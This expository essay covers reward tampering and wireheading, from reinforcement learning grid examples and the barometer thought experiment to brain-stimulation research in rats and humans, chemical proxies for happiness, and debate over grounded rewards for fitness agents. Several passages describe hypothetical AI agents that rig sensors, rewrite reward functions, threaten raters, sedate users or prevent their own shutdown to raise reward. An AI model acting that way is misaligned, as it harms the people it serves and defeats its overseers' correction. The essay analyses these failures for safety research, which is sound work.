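# Goals Defined by Their Physical or Computational Implementation, and the Incentive to Alter It

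## What it means to define a goal by its implementation

People often define a goal in terms of a physical thing that produces or measures the outcome they care about. A city that wants clean air sets a limit on the number an air monitor reports. A programmer who wants a clean office gives a robot points whenever its camera stops detecting a mess. Putting a filter over the monitor's inlet or a cloth over the camera would meet these goals without cleaning the air or the office. In artificial intelligence (AI), this is usually called reward tampering or wireheading. The second term recalls experiments in which rats pressed a button to send current into their own brains.

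The target is the outcome the designer wants, such as clean air. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as the monitor's reading. Proxies can mislead in many ways, but the problem here is specifically that a proxy depends on equipment, and whoever has to meet the goal may have access to that equipment.

Most of the precise work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, a way of training a program (the agent) by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over the long run. A can-collecting robot might get +1 for each can, and a chess program +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The choice of numbers matters because they define the task. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's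 standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them while losing the game.

Tampering breaks the same chapter's assumption that an agent cannot change how its reward is computed. Robots and animals presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but Sutton and Barto place that computation in the agent's environment because the reward defines the task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". This assumption is harmless on paper but can be false in a real machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that even a reward as abstract as points in a game "must be computed somewhere", for instance in transistors or in a sensor. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware. The paper concludes that nobody can build a perfectly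 faithful implementation of an abstract objective, since some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function.

### Levels, substrates and anchors

The difference between a score and the transistors that store it is an example of a general distinction between levels of description. David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. He illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

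The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the method, meaning a way of writing numbers, such as decimal digits, and a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that cannot lose at tic-tac-toe. Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled, with many options at each.

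Anchoring a goal means fixing what it refers to by naming something at a particular level: a chemical, a sensor reading, a state of the world, or a concept. A shopkeeper who wants correct bills can ask for the sum of the prices or for certain digits on the display. Asking for digits anchors the goal to the display, so a cashier can meet the request by taping a paper number over the display, without adding up the prices.

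The display is part of the substrate, the physical or computational machinery that realises or measures the target. Marr uses "physical substrates" to mean hardware. Matt Farr and colleagues, whose AI safety project MoSSAIC appears in Groundless' *Research*, a list of the research group's work, use the word more broadly. They provisionally define a substrate as the programmable environment that implements a system, which includes Marr's level of method as well as the hardware. When a language model predicts the next word or word fragment, the design of its neural network and the chips are both substrates of that computation. A later, formal version from the project gives a substrate four components: the inputs it accepts, the rule that turns inputs into behaviour, the resources it can use, and the part of the behaviour that an observer can see. The observable part matters most for goals.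 For example, a bank whose fraud detector monitors only web transfers will miss the same fraud when it happens by telephone.

Whether something is substrate depends on the level of the target. A barometer's needle is substrate to a forecaster who wants to know about the weather. For a technician who repairs barometers, an accurate needle is the target, and the metal capsule and spring behind it are the substrate.

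Descriptions at different levels can diverge because one higher-level state can arise from many different lower-level states, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Humans, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems are very different. They are unlikely to share one physical-chemical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain, so Putnam concluded that pain is not identical to any such state. Temperature is a non-mental example. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The formula is different in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in a lattice, and a vacuum can have a temperature even with no molecules in it.

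David Lewis answered Putnam that identities of this kind hold within a domain. "Pain is this brain state" can be true of humans and false of molluscs, much as the kinetic-energy formula is true of gases. The same point applies to goals. A proxy can be excellent under the conditions its designer had in mind, but an agent can change those conditions. Many physical arrangements can produce the same measurement. A goal defined as a high barometer reading is met whether the reading is high because the weather is fine, because someone has put the barometer in a pressurised box, or because the needle has jammed.

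### The reward chain and where an agent can alter it

In a learning system the machinery between the target and the agent forms a chain:

state of the world → sensor → stored reading → reward function → reward signal → learning

In the office robot example, a camera photographs the three messes in the office and a memory chip holds the image. The reward function, a program, counts the messes in the image and turns the count into a number, the reward signal. The designer cares about the office, but the learning algorithm shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever preceded high values of the signal.

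Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three points at which an agent can interfere: the reward function, the inputs to the function, and the feedback with which people train or correct it. Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area and receives

reward = p × (diamonds in the area) + q × (rocks in the area).

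The designer intends p = 1 and q = −1, so that only diamonds earn reward. The program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, which is corrected when the agent visits a square that represents the user. Two other squares flip p and q between −1 and 1 when the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will tamper with the reward function by setting both to 1, then collect everything. Walking around the user to avoid the correction is tampering with feedback. In a variant of the grid, the agent can tamper with the inputs by adding fake diamonds to its camera image.

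Everitt and colleagues count flipping one of these squares as tampering because the designer assumed that the agent would leave them alone. The layout of the grid doesn't mark the move as cheating, and it would be legitimate in a puzzle game whose rules included the squares.

Reward hacking is broader than tampering and covers any way of getting high reward that the designer did not want, whether or not anything in the chain that produces the reward has changed. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using more bleach and therefore pours it down the drain. The measurement is accurate and the reward function runs as written, so this is reward hacking without tampering.

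Authors apply "wireheading" to different parts of the chain. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses it only for rewriting the source code of the reward function. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, uses it for an agent that takes control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses it for manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task. An introductory article, *What is wireheading*, also applies it to a powerful AI that has the goal of making humans happy and gives them large doses of heroin. From here on, wireheading means reward tampering in which an agent directly increases its own reward signal. Sensor tampering means changing an instrument, or its immediate surroundings, so that it reports the wanted value.

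### From the reward counter to the atmosphere

Definitions like these are less precise than they look. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) tests the idea on an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure.

An AI that rewrites its internal reward counter is tampering by any account, and is wireheading in the narrow sense. Altering the wire that feeds the counter is much the same. If the AI threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire, it is tampering with feedback, even though the hardware is unchanged. If it takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high, that is sensor tampering.

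Now suppose the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Each barometer still correctly measures the pressure of the air around it. Armstrong still calls this wireheading, and it is sensor tampering in the terms above, because the readings no longer carry information about the atmosphere. Finally, suppose the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which raises the pressure everywhere. The AI has changed what its designer asked it to change, but in a way that no designer who wanted pleasant weather would accept. Armstrong hesitates to call this wireheading and in the end does not.

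By his definition, an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a measurement channel much smaller than the thing it measures, and the channel then stops measuring that thing. He grants that "much smaller" has no exact boundary. If the domes grew and merged until one enclosed the planet, clear tampering would gradually become a legitimate way to raise the pressure. One commenter on the post objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. If so, the borderline cases may seldom matter in practice. Whether an agent is wireheading also depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer's real aim was a high reading, for example to win a contest, the small domes would be the right answer.

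In another reply, a commenter asks why wireheading should be separated from other reward hacking, since a reward function that matched the real goal would fix both. The answer in the same thread is that partial fixes for the two may differ. With the barometers, for example, a tamper-proof seal protects the needle but does nothing about carbon dioxide.

### The incentive in one step

Even an agent that acts only once might have reason to tamper with its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider such an agent, which receives a single reward. A judge looks at the state of the world after the action and issues a number, as a chess judge might issue 1 for a win. The number reaches the agent through a reward sensor, which the action may have altered. If the action rigged the sensor to always report 1, the agent receives 1 whatever number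 the judge issued.

In an invented example, honest work brings the world to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sensor reads 0.7. Tampering leaves the world at 0 and makes the sensor read 1, but the agent loses c in effort, time or risk of a penalty.

| Action | True state | Reading | Score by the reading | Score by the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 − c | −c |

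If the score depends on the reading, tampering scores 1 − c, which beats the 0.7 from not tampering when c is below 0.3. Tampering gains nothing if the score depends on the true state, and it still lowers the score by c.

The threshold of 0.3 is the gap between a perfect reading and the best reading honest work can achieve, so it depends on the task. The threshold for making tampering worse than honest work would be 0.05 if honest work could reach 0.95, and 0.8 if it could reach only 0.2. Other things being equal, harder tasks need better protection for their measuring equipment.

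Scoring by the true state is harder than it looks in the table, because something has to determine that state before assigning a score. If a sensor and a program do this, the agent is again scored by the reading, and the original problem remains.

### Three separate questions

The one-step comparison shows only whether tampering scores higher, not whether the agent can tamper or whether learning leads it to do so.

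Everitt and colleagues use "instrumental goal" to mean a means to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Assessments of what agents can do become outdated quickly. In 2021 they judged that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but language models have since tampered with their own reward in experiments.

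What an agent learns to do can differ from both. An agent that never tries the tampering action gets no reward for it, and may keep doing the intended task even when tampering would earn more. An agent may also keep tampering when finishing the task would earn more. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found this with a standard learning algorithm on a small grid task in which agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned extra reward for relieving simulated needs, and some of them had an action that reset the needs at once. The extra reward could never total more than 0.75 in an episode. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent with the reset action could earn at least 1.46 by using it once or twice and then finishing the task.

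The agents did not learn to do that. They solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and their choice of actions stayed close to random. In one of the settings, Metoyer then added a penalty for each press. The agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, although finishing the task had earned more reward even without a penalty.

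## Electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began with a chance observation at McGill University in Montreal. Late in 1953 the psychologist James Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an enclosure about five feet square, and pressed a button to stimulate it each time it approached one corner. Other researchers had seen brain stimulation act as a punishment in cats, and Olds more or less expected the rat to avoid the corner, but it kept going back. He could lead the rat in any direction by stimulating it whenever it stepped that way, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a 1960s review from the University of Michigan.

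Such an electrode acts on the reward chain after the senses and before learning. The current activates machinery that normally strengthens whatever behaviour led to food or a mate, even though the rat has found neither. A rat that presses a lever to get the current is wireheading in the narrow sense, although the experimenter installed the wire.

### The 1954 experiment

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever in a box. Each of the 15 rats had an electrode in one part of its brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, the lever delivered current for three hours a day and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The period without current served as a control, because rats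 also press levers for other reasons. The researchers divided each session into half-minutes and calculated the share in which the rat responded at least once. Afterwards they killed the rats and located the electrode sites under a microscope.

| Electrode site | Rats | Responding, current on | Responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
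| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area, just above the hypothalamus in the middle of the brain, gave the clearest result. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes Olds and Milner calling the control that septal stimulation gave them over an animal "extreme" and possibly greater than that of any reward previously used on animals. But they had only four rats with septal electrodes, and their scoring treated one press in half a minute the same as fifty. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, pressed only when the lever delivered no current, so the current seems to have punished them.

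### How hard rats worked for the current

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. When pressing brought no reward, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay under the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding stimulation raised the rate to 200 or more even in the first hour. The highest rates were about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 in part of the midbrain. In an early attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random, 36 of 76 electrodes made rats seek stimulation, 11 made them avoid it and 29 did neither.

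Olds had hungry rats run a maze with a stimulation pedal at the end, to test whether their fast pressing was just a twitch set off by the current. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. The rats had received no current since the day before, so they were running for stimulation they had learned to expect. By the end they ran as fast as equally hungry rats running for food.

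To measure the strength of the drive, Olds put a lever on each side of an electrified grid. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. The shock to its feet increased as the test went on. Well-fed rats tolerated far more pain to get stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to get a meal. Olds estimated that the drive was sometimes at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

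Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever until they nearly collapsed. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down when they had the lever all day, unlike the rats in popular accounts, which press until they collapse or starve. One with an electrode in the septal area, the site that made the 1954 paper famous, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

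Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested whether rats would give up food and water for brain stimulation. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and excluded six that didn't press the stimulation lever often enough. The other 16 learned to press a second lever for water, which they could get only in a daily half-hour session. For four days both levers worked. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, while the other eight kept drinking at a steady rate. When the researchers repeated the test with food, the same eight rats neglected the food.

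All eight of these rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, or in the midbrain area where its fibres converge. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz also recorded when each rat had stimulated itself, and later delivered the same pattern of current while only the water or food lever worked. The rats did not press less for water or food, so the current was not making them feel full or preventing them from pressing. They had neglected food and water because they were busy pressing for stimulation.

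Even at an effective site, rats do not always want as much current as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both delivered stimulation, but one slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. In sessions of four and six hours, the rats switched between levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. The value of stimulation can also depend on the animal's physical state. Olds found that one castrated rat pressed for a weak current when he gave it testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low. Another rat pressed three times as often when hungry, though only at one level of current.

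### Human patients

Several groups put electrodes in people's brains in the 1950s and 1960s, usually as an attempted treatment. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* lists reports of "extreme euphoria" from electrodes near the pathway that rats worked hardest to stimulate, and of a milder sense of wellbeing from sites further forward. A few patients said they wanted to marry the investigator.

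The best-known work is by Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. In 1963 he described two men who each carried a stimulator with three buttons, each wired to a different part of the brain. One, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach one but never did. The other, who had epilepsy, pressed one button more than the others even though it irritated him, because it made him feel he was about to recall a memory and he wanted to bring it into focus.

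Some of the pressing in these experiments was probably obedience, which is a reason to distrust the counts. Heath's laboratory also found that a man who was pressing steadily for stimulation went on at the same rate after the researchers turned the current off, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He had a tray of food beside him and had not eaten for seven hours. He later said he had known that he could stop and eat.

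Heath's experiments raise serious ethical problems. Many of his subjects were psychiatric patients who depended on him for their care, so it is doubtful that they consented freely to brain surgery with no established benefit. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported an attempt to make a 24-year-old gay man heterosexual. They let him stimulate his septal area, up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when they disconnected him. They later brought a prostitute to the laboratory to have sex with him while they recorded his brain activity. Patients who depended on their doctor also had strong reasons to tell him what he hoped to hear, which weakens their reports of pleasure as evidence.

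In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, not to produce pleasure. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. This is one patient, and most people with therapeutic implants do nothing of the kind, but hers is one of the most literal cases of human wireheading in the medical literature.

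### Wanting and liking

Olds and Milner measured lever-pressing and inferred pleasure from it. Olds titled his 1956 article in Scientific American *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credits the two with having "brought pleasure into the brain". But Heath's patient with the elusive memory suggests that the inference can be wrong.

In rats, a rewarding current in the brain's feeding system often increased hunger. This is hard to reconcile with the view, held by many psychologists of the time, that a reward is whatever reduces a drive such as hunger. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when the current came on also pressed at a high rate to turn it on. The two effects don't always occur together, since none of Rossi and Stutz's 16 rats ate or drank in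 response to stimulation.

Relief is a weak reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge reviews the evidence in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. In some studies, rats did not press a lever that sent food straight into their stomachs, but they learned to press it if they got a taste of saccharin at the same time. In another study, hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go directly into their stomachs, and ran to a place where they could drink it.

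Berridge's explanation distinguishes liking from wanting, both of which the word "reward" can cover. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward, which *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a paper from his laboratory, calls its hedonic impact. Wanting is incentive motivation, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on behaviour. A person can want something in this sense even after deciding they would rather not have it.

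To separate wanting from liking, an experimenter needs a measure of liking that does not depend on how hard an animal works. Berridge used facial reactions to taste. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward pathways, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar touched their tongues. Dopamine thus seemed necessary for wanting but not for liking. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied the same measure to the hypothalamic stimulation that makes rats eat. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. They did not, and some of their reactions to the taste became more negative.

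A newer experiment is consistent with this account, though it supports it less directly. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, rats could turn on a laser that activated cells in the hypothalamus, either by touching a spout or by going to a particular place. They did both more often after extended experience of the laser, and rats with larger increases in spout-touching also tended to have larger increases in preference for the place. The paper attributes both increases to incentive motivation, but it did not show that the laser was unpleasant, or even neutral. Facial reactions are also limited as evidence, because they measure the response to a taste and may reveal little about how an electrode feels to a rat when no food is present.

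If Berridge is right, stimulation can increase pursuit without increasing pleasure, and early researchers were wrong to identify the stimulated sites as the substrate of pleasure. This adds a second problem to anchoring a goal to activity in the brain. Suppose someone wants a rat to be happy and defines the goal as strong activity at the sites where rats press fastest for stimulation. An electrode would meet that goal without giving the rat any of the things that normally make rats happy. Protecting the brain from electrodes would prevent this, but the rat still might not be happy when the goal is met, because activity at those sites may produce wanting instead of pleasure. Some patients did report euphoria, so this second problem probably depends on the site, and a very high pressing rate is not enough to show whether a site produces pleasure or only wanting.

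### Why most people do not seek stimulation

The technology for stimulating the brain's reward system is 70 years old, but hardly anyone asks for it, partly because brain surgery is dangerous and surgeons are reluctant to operate for this purpose. Another reason is that most people have never experienced the stimulation, just as an agent may never have tried tampering. Olds's rats began to search for the pedal only after their first stimulation.

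But people know about stimulation and heroin without having tried either, and most still don't want them. Tomasik (2014) attributes this to when an agent evaluates an action. An agent that judges the action beforehand, by its current goals, will usually see that rigging its reward reading doesn't advance those goals. He applies this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, altered to make a person believe that they, their family and the world are perfectly happy. Most people would refuse to enter because their children would still need looking after, although they would have no complaints once inside.

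Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes the mechanism in terms of reinforcement learning. He treats the human brain as a learner with a built-in reward function, which responds to what has just happened, and a learned value function, which estimates how good a plan is before the learner carries it out. Training pulls the value function towards the reward function, but the two can differ on things the learner has not yet experienced. For example, when someone avoids an addictive drug for fear of addiction, the reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but the value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the person acts on the value function's score.

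Some people go further and change how their reward system will respond to a drug. Naltrexone blocks the receptors on which opioids act, so a dose of heroin has little effect. Disulfiram interferes with the breakdown of alcohol, so drinking causes flushing and nausea. Byrnes counts taking either as editing one's own reward function to match one's values. This is the reverse of wireheading, since the person lowers a future reward. It is sensible from the person's point of view, but Byrnes worries that an artificial agent could likewise rewrite the reward function its programmer wrote to steer it.

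This account, at least in its simple form, fails to explain addiction. Heroin acts on the same system as Olds's electrodes. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin makes rats more responsive to stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, and that morphine still does so after weeks of intermittent doses. Once a person has taken such a drug, the reward updates their value function, and their earlier judgement is less protected. Many people with an addiction also sincerely judge in advance that they should not take the drug and then take it, which would not happen if the value function always determined what they did.

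The medicines have the same weakness. Disulfiram works only if the drinker keeps taking it. Richard Fuller and colleagues tested it on 605 American veterans in a trial published in 1986. Men given a full dose were no more likely to stay abstinent for a year than men given a dose too small to work or none at all. The researchers judged that only about a fifth of the patients had taken their treatment as directed.

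Byrnes could reply that the value function changes with the situation, so that a plan to drink scores badly at the clinic in the morning but well outside a bar at night. This is plausible, and it fits Berridge's idea that a reminder of a reward can trigger wanting that conflicts with the person's considered judgement. But it makes the argument much less reassuring, because present values then protect a person only while those values last, unless the person uses that time to put the drug out of reach. The fact that people avoid drugs does show that a learner shaped by reward need not pursue reward whenever it can, which matters to the dispute over whether trained AI agents aim at reward. It is weaker evidence about a learner that has already had the reward. Portenoy's patient, for example, at times begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back each time.

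## Bodily and chemical measures as stand-ins for wellbeing

Someone who wants a machine to make people happy might define happiness as a high level of serotonin or dopamine, two chemicals popularly credited with producing good moods. Laboratories can measure both, but a chemical level is an even looser stand-in for wellbeing than the brain activity that Olds's electrodes triggered, because the same molecule serves unrelated functions in different parts of the body.

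### What serotonin and dopamine do

Serotonin carries signals between nerve cells in the brain. It helps regulate sleep, appetite and impulse control as well as mood, according to the review *Mood, food, and obesity*, yet 80–90% of the body's supply is in the gut. Little of the serotonin in the blood enters the brain, so the instruction "raise serotonin" is ambiguous about which organ to target. Some gut tumours release large amounts of serotonin, so a machine scored by a blood test for it would have a reason to let them grow, even though patients with these tumours suffer flushing, diarrhoea and sometimes damaged heart valves.

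Researchers disagree about how far serotonin in the brain affects mood. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, examined 17 studies, most of them reviews or pooled analyses, and found no consistent evidence that depressed people have less serotonin or less serotonin activity. Depriving healthy volunteers of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, did not lower mood in most of them. One of the pooled analyses found that women taking antidepressants had less serotonin in their blood than women who were neither depressed nor taking the drugs. A machine with the goal of raising blood serotonin could therefore take patients off antidepressants.

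Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, reject the review's conclusion. They point out that tryptophan depletion considerably lowered mood in people with a history of depression who were not taking antidepressants, and that depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood. These findings make it hard to maintain that serotonin has nothing to do with depression, but they don't show that extra serotonin makes people who aren't vulnerable to depression happier.

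Dopamine is a poor measure of wellbeing for a different reason. It seems to drive wanting more than liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) adds human evidence to the experiments on rats. People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when apathetic about such rewards. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. They reported that both buttons were worthless and delivered only saline, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

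Dopamine also helps control movement, which is why losing it makes Parkinson's patients move slowly, stiffen and shake. Some take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a French study in which 46% of patients on these drugs developed an impulse control disorder within five years. These disorders mainly involve uncontrollable gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or binge eating. The patients would count as successes under a goal stated in terms of dopamine activity.

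### Drugs, implants and replacement tissue

A machine that had to raise someone's dopamine could use levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, or an electrode like those in Heath's patients. It could also add tissue, as surgeons already do for Parkinson's disease. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* (Nakanishi, Yamakado and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kyoto in which seven patients received millions of cells, grown from a donor's stem cells, that mature into dopamine-producing neurons. Two years later, brain scans showed more dopamine production, and four of the six patients assessed moved better off their medication. *Stem cell treatments and Parkinson's disease* notes that their scan readings were still well below those of healthy people.

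Earlier operations with fetal tissue show that a graft can produce dopamine without reliably helping the patient. Scans confirmed that some of the grafts survived and made dopamine. But double-blind trials in the 1990s did not reproduce the improvement doctors had reported in the first patients, and some patients developed involuntary movements. Researchers now judge these operations mainly by safety and by how well patients move. A machine scored only by the scan would have a reason to keep adding cells. If its goal didn't specify whose dopamine to raise, it could meet the goal by growing the same cells in a vat, without treating any patient.

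Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply the same reasoning to a more careful definition. They imagine a programmer who consults neuroscientists and defines pleasure as a "pleasure gloss", the extra activity that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. A very powerful machine could use drugs or surgery to apply the maximum gloss to every human sensation. It could also rebuild people's brains to attach the gloss to one easily provided experience, such as lying still on the ground. If the programmer instead counts anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the definition no longer requires humans, and the machine might build trillions of tiny artificial minds and run each one's reward signal at its maximum.

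In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) considers such scenarios incoherent. He argues that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, so it would take its programmers' protests as evidence of a mistake. This is a reasonable expectation of a system that treats its instructions as evidence of what somebody wants, but less reasonable for an agent whose reward function reads a dopamine sensor. Such an agent could learn that its programmers meant something else, but its reward would still depend on the sensor.

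### Fitness data as a reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose rewarding AI agents for bodily measurements, as part of a plan for agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Sutton co-wrote the textbook that places the computation of reward beyond the agent's control. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company around the idea, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

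Developers of language models usually base rewards on what people think of the model's output. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", because the rater scores a piece of advice before anyone has acted on it. The score therefore isn't tied to what the advice would do. Relying on these scores also keeps the agent from discovering a strategy better than the ones its raters appreciate.

They prefer "grounded" rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. An agent that teaches Spanish could be rewarded based on exam results, and one that works on global warming could be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded signals too. Someone who eats a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence about the recipe than the opinion of an expert who has only read it.

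For a user who types "improve my fitness", Silver and Sutton suggest a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. A neural network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. In its simplest form, the function might be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

Learning would then happen at two levels. At the lower level, the agent would change its behaviour to increase the reward. At the upper level, the system would change the reward function, here the three weights, to increase the user's reported satisfaction. If the agent kept urging a user to walk on an injured knee, for example, the user would complain and the system would lower the weight on steps. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning that needs no human involvement.

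Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to maximise paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. They say that in their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward function before that happened, much as people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

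### Byrnes's reply

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers how an agent could earn the most reward in the fitness example. If the reward function counts the steps that a wearable tracker registers, the agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. If it somehow counts only the user's real steps, the agent can force the user to exercise endlessly and prevent them from turning the agent off.

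Using a paint shaker to log steps is sensor tampering, while endless exercise is reward hacking without tampering, because the steps are real. Sedation is harder to classify because the user really is unconscious but not naturally asleep, and a tracker that infers sleep from stillness may not distinguish the two. Heart rate has a similar weakness. A low resting heart rate is often a sign of fitness, but beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, lower it within hours in people who never exercise.

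Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that the upper level would correct such behaviour. He takes the upper level to be a small learning system inside the reward function, though he admits that this is a big "if". Users press a "good" or "bad" button, and the system uses the presses to choose among reward functions, for instance by weighting 100 different measurements. Byrnes calls the options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that choosing among them doesn't help if every one rewards something dangerous.

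The problem can move from one measurement to another. Suppose, for example, that an agent's reward is steps divided by 10,000 plus hours of sleep divided by 8, and the agent has three plans.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Sleep recorded | Reward | Reward with each part capped at 1 | Reward for sleep only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 8,000 | 7.2 hours | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 40,000 | 7.2 hours | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
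| Sedation | 2,000 | 16 hours | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At first the paint shaker earns the most. If the user complains and the upper level removes steps from the reward, sedation becomes the best plan. Capping each part at 1 makes sedation worse than coaching and cuts the paint shaker's lead over coaching from 3.2 to 0.2. The remaining lead exists because a perfect reading still earns more than the real reading that coaching produces.

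A neural network could learn a much better function than these. It might learn that 16 hours of sleep is a bad sign, or that nobody walks 40,000 steps at a perfectly even pace. Byrnes in effect challenges others to write down a reward function, and he will explain how an agent could exploit it. This doesn't prove that every function the network could learn would be dangerous. But Silver and Sutton have given only a sketch, so they haven't shown that a safe function exists either.

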